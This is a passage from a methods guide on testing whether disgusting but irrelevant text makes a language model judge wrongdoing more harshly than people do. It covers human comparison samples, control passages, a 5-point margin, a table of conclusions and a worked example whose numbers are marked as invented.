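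### Using an effect that psychologists dispute

An evaluator can still test disputed effects. It is worth knowing whether disgust changes a model's moral judgments even if psychologists never agree on whether it changes people's. But it is a mistake to treat one side of the dispute as the right answer, as Tak and colleagues did when they counted harsher ratings under disgust as alignment with humans. Treating the failed replications as proof that disgust has no effect on people would be a similar mistake.

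The alternative is to treat the disputed effect as an open question. The evaluator gives people and models the same items and reports how much each group's judgments shift, with uncertainty intervals. A model gets no credit for shifting in the published direction or for not shifting. To decide whether a shift is a fault, the evaluator separately considers whether the factor should influence a careful judge.

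This approach takes more work than copying a number from an abstract, but the result stays useful if the psychological evidence changes. If a better experiment on disgust appears in five years, readers can compare the model's shift with the new human estimate, whereas they would have to discard a score such as "72 percent human-aligned."

### Does disgust make a model harsher?

The claim to test is that reading a disgusting but irrelevant passage makes a judge rate wrongdoing more harshly, on a scale from 0 to 100, than reading a neutral passage does. The claim is about text, so it does not cover the effect of a real smell on people or of activation steering on a model.

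The best human estimate for disgust in general is the 1.7-point difference that Ghelfi and colleagues found between the bitter drink and water. Their Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses predict the data, favored no effect over the original claim. The evaluator still needs a new human sample, because tasting a drink differs from reading a passage of text. The closest human evidence comes from written memories of disgust, where the large replication found no direct effect, but remembering something disgusting also differs from reading about a stranger's kitchen.

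The disgusting passage could describe a kitchen drain that has backed up after a storm, with nobody at fault. A second passage could describe the same kitchen during a freezing power cut, which is unpleasant but not disgusting, and two neutral passages could describe it on ordinary days. Each person reads one passage and then rates six acts of wrongdoing from a newly written set of 60. The model gets the same passages and acts, with one combination per conversation and no mention of an experiment.

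Suppose the model will sort complaints by seriousness, and the evaluator finds that a shift of less than 5 points hardly changes the order, so the margin is 5 points. Ghelfi and colleagues' results imply a standard deviation of about 17 points, so showing that a human shift is smaller than the margin would take roughly 200 people per passage. The evaluator can't make up for a small set of acts by running the model thousands of times, because repeated answers about one act give no information about the others.

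For the known-effect control, people and the model also judge new stories about harmful and helpful side effects. A model that rates both kinds alike may be giving the same number to everything, so the evaluator shouldn't draw conclusions if the drain passage doesn't change its ratings. For the no-effect control, the evaluator compares the model's ratings after the two neutral passages. If they differ by more than 5 points, almost any introduction can change the model's ratings, and a similar difference after the drain passage can't be attributed to disgust.

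The table gives the conclusions the evaluator would write down in advance, assuming both controls work. "Harsher" means the whole confidence interval for the shift lies above 5 points. "Negligible" means an equivalence test shows the shift is smaller than 5 points in either direction. Anything else is "unclear", except a shift of more than 5 points toward leniency, which would contradict the amplification hypothesis but would still be a fault in an adviser.

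| People | Model | What the evaluator may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Negligible | The passage has no important effect on either. The model is a sound judge in this respect. |
| Negligible | Harsher | The model has a fault that people don't share to an important degree. |
| Harsher | Negligible | The model is a poor stand-in for people on these items, but a better judge. |
| Harsher | Harsher | The model shares a human bias. It may be a good stand-in if the sizes match, but it has a fault as an adviser. |
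| Unclear | Harsher | The model has a fault as an adviser. Nothing follows about whether it resembles people. |
| Unclear | Negligible | The model is a sound judge in this respect. Nothing follows about whether it resembles people. |
| Any result | Unclear | The evaluator needs more acts before drawing a conclusion about the model. |

A result showing harsher human judgments would conflict with most replications, so the evaluator should replicate it before anyone uses it as a reference finding.

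The freezing kitchen shows whether disgust is responsible. If the model becomes 8 points harsher after the drain and also after the power cut, unpleasant text in general affects it. That is still a fault in a model that sorts complaints, but it doesn't support any claim about disgust. If the model shifts only after the drain, the evaluator can rerun the test with prompts that name the experiment to check whether the model learned this from psychology papers.

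Suppose the model's shift is 8 points, with an interval from 6 to 10, and the human shift is 1 point, with an interval from −2 to 4. (These numbers are invented.) The model counts as harsher and people as negligible. The difference between them is 7 points, and its margin of error combines the two:

7 ± √(2² + 3²) = 7 ± 3.6

The interval for the difference runs from 3.4 to 10.6 points. The evaluator can say that disgusting text affects the model more than it affects people, and that the effect on the model is large enough to matter, but can't yet say that the difference is larger than 5 points.

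A second team should then repeat the test on the model. Reuel and colleagues found that 98 percent of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection had results from only one party. When several organizations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5 percent about half the time. The second team should write its own passages, because otherwise a quirk in one description of a drain could be mistaken for an effect of disgust.
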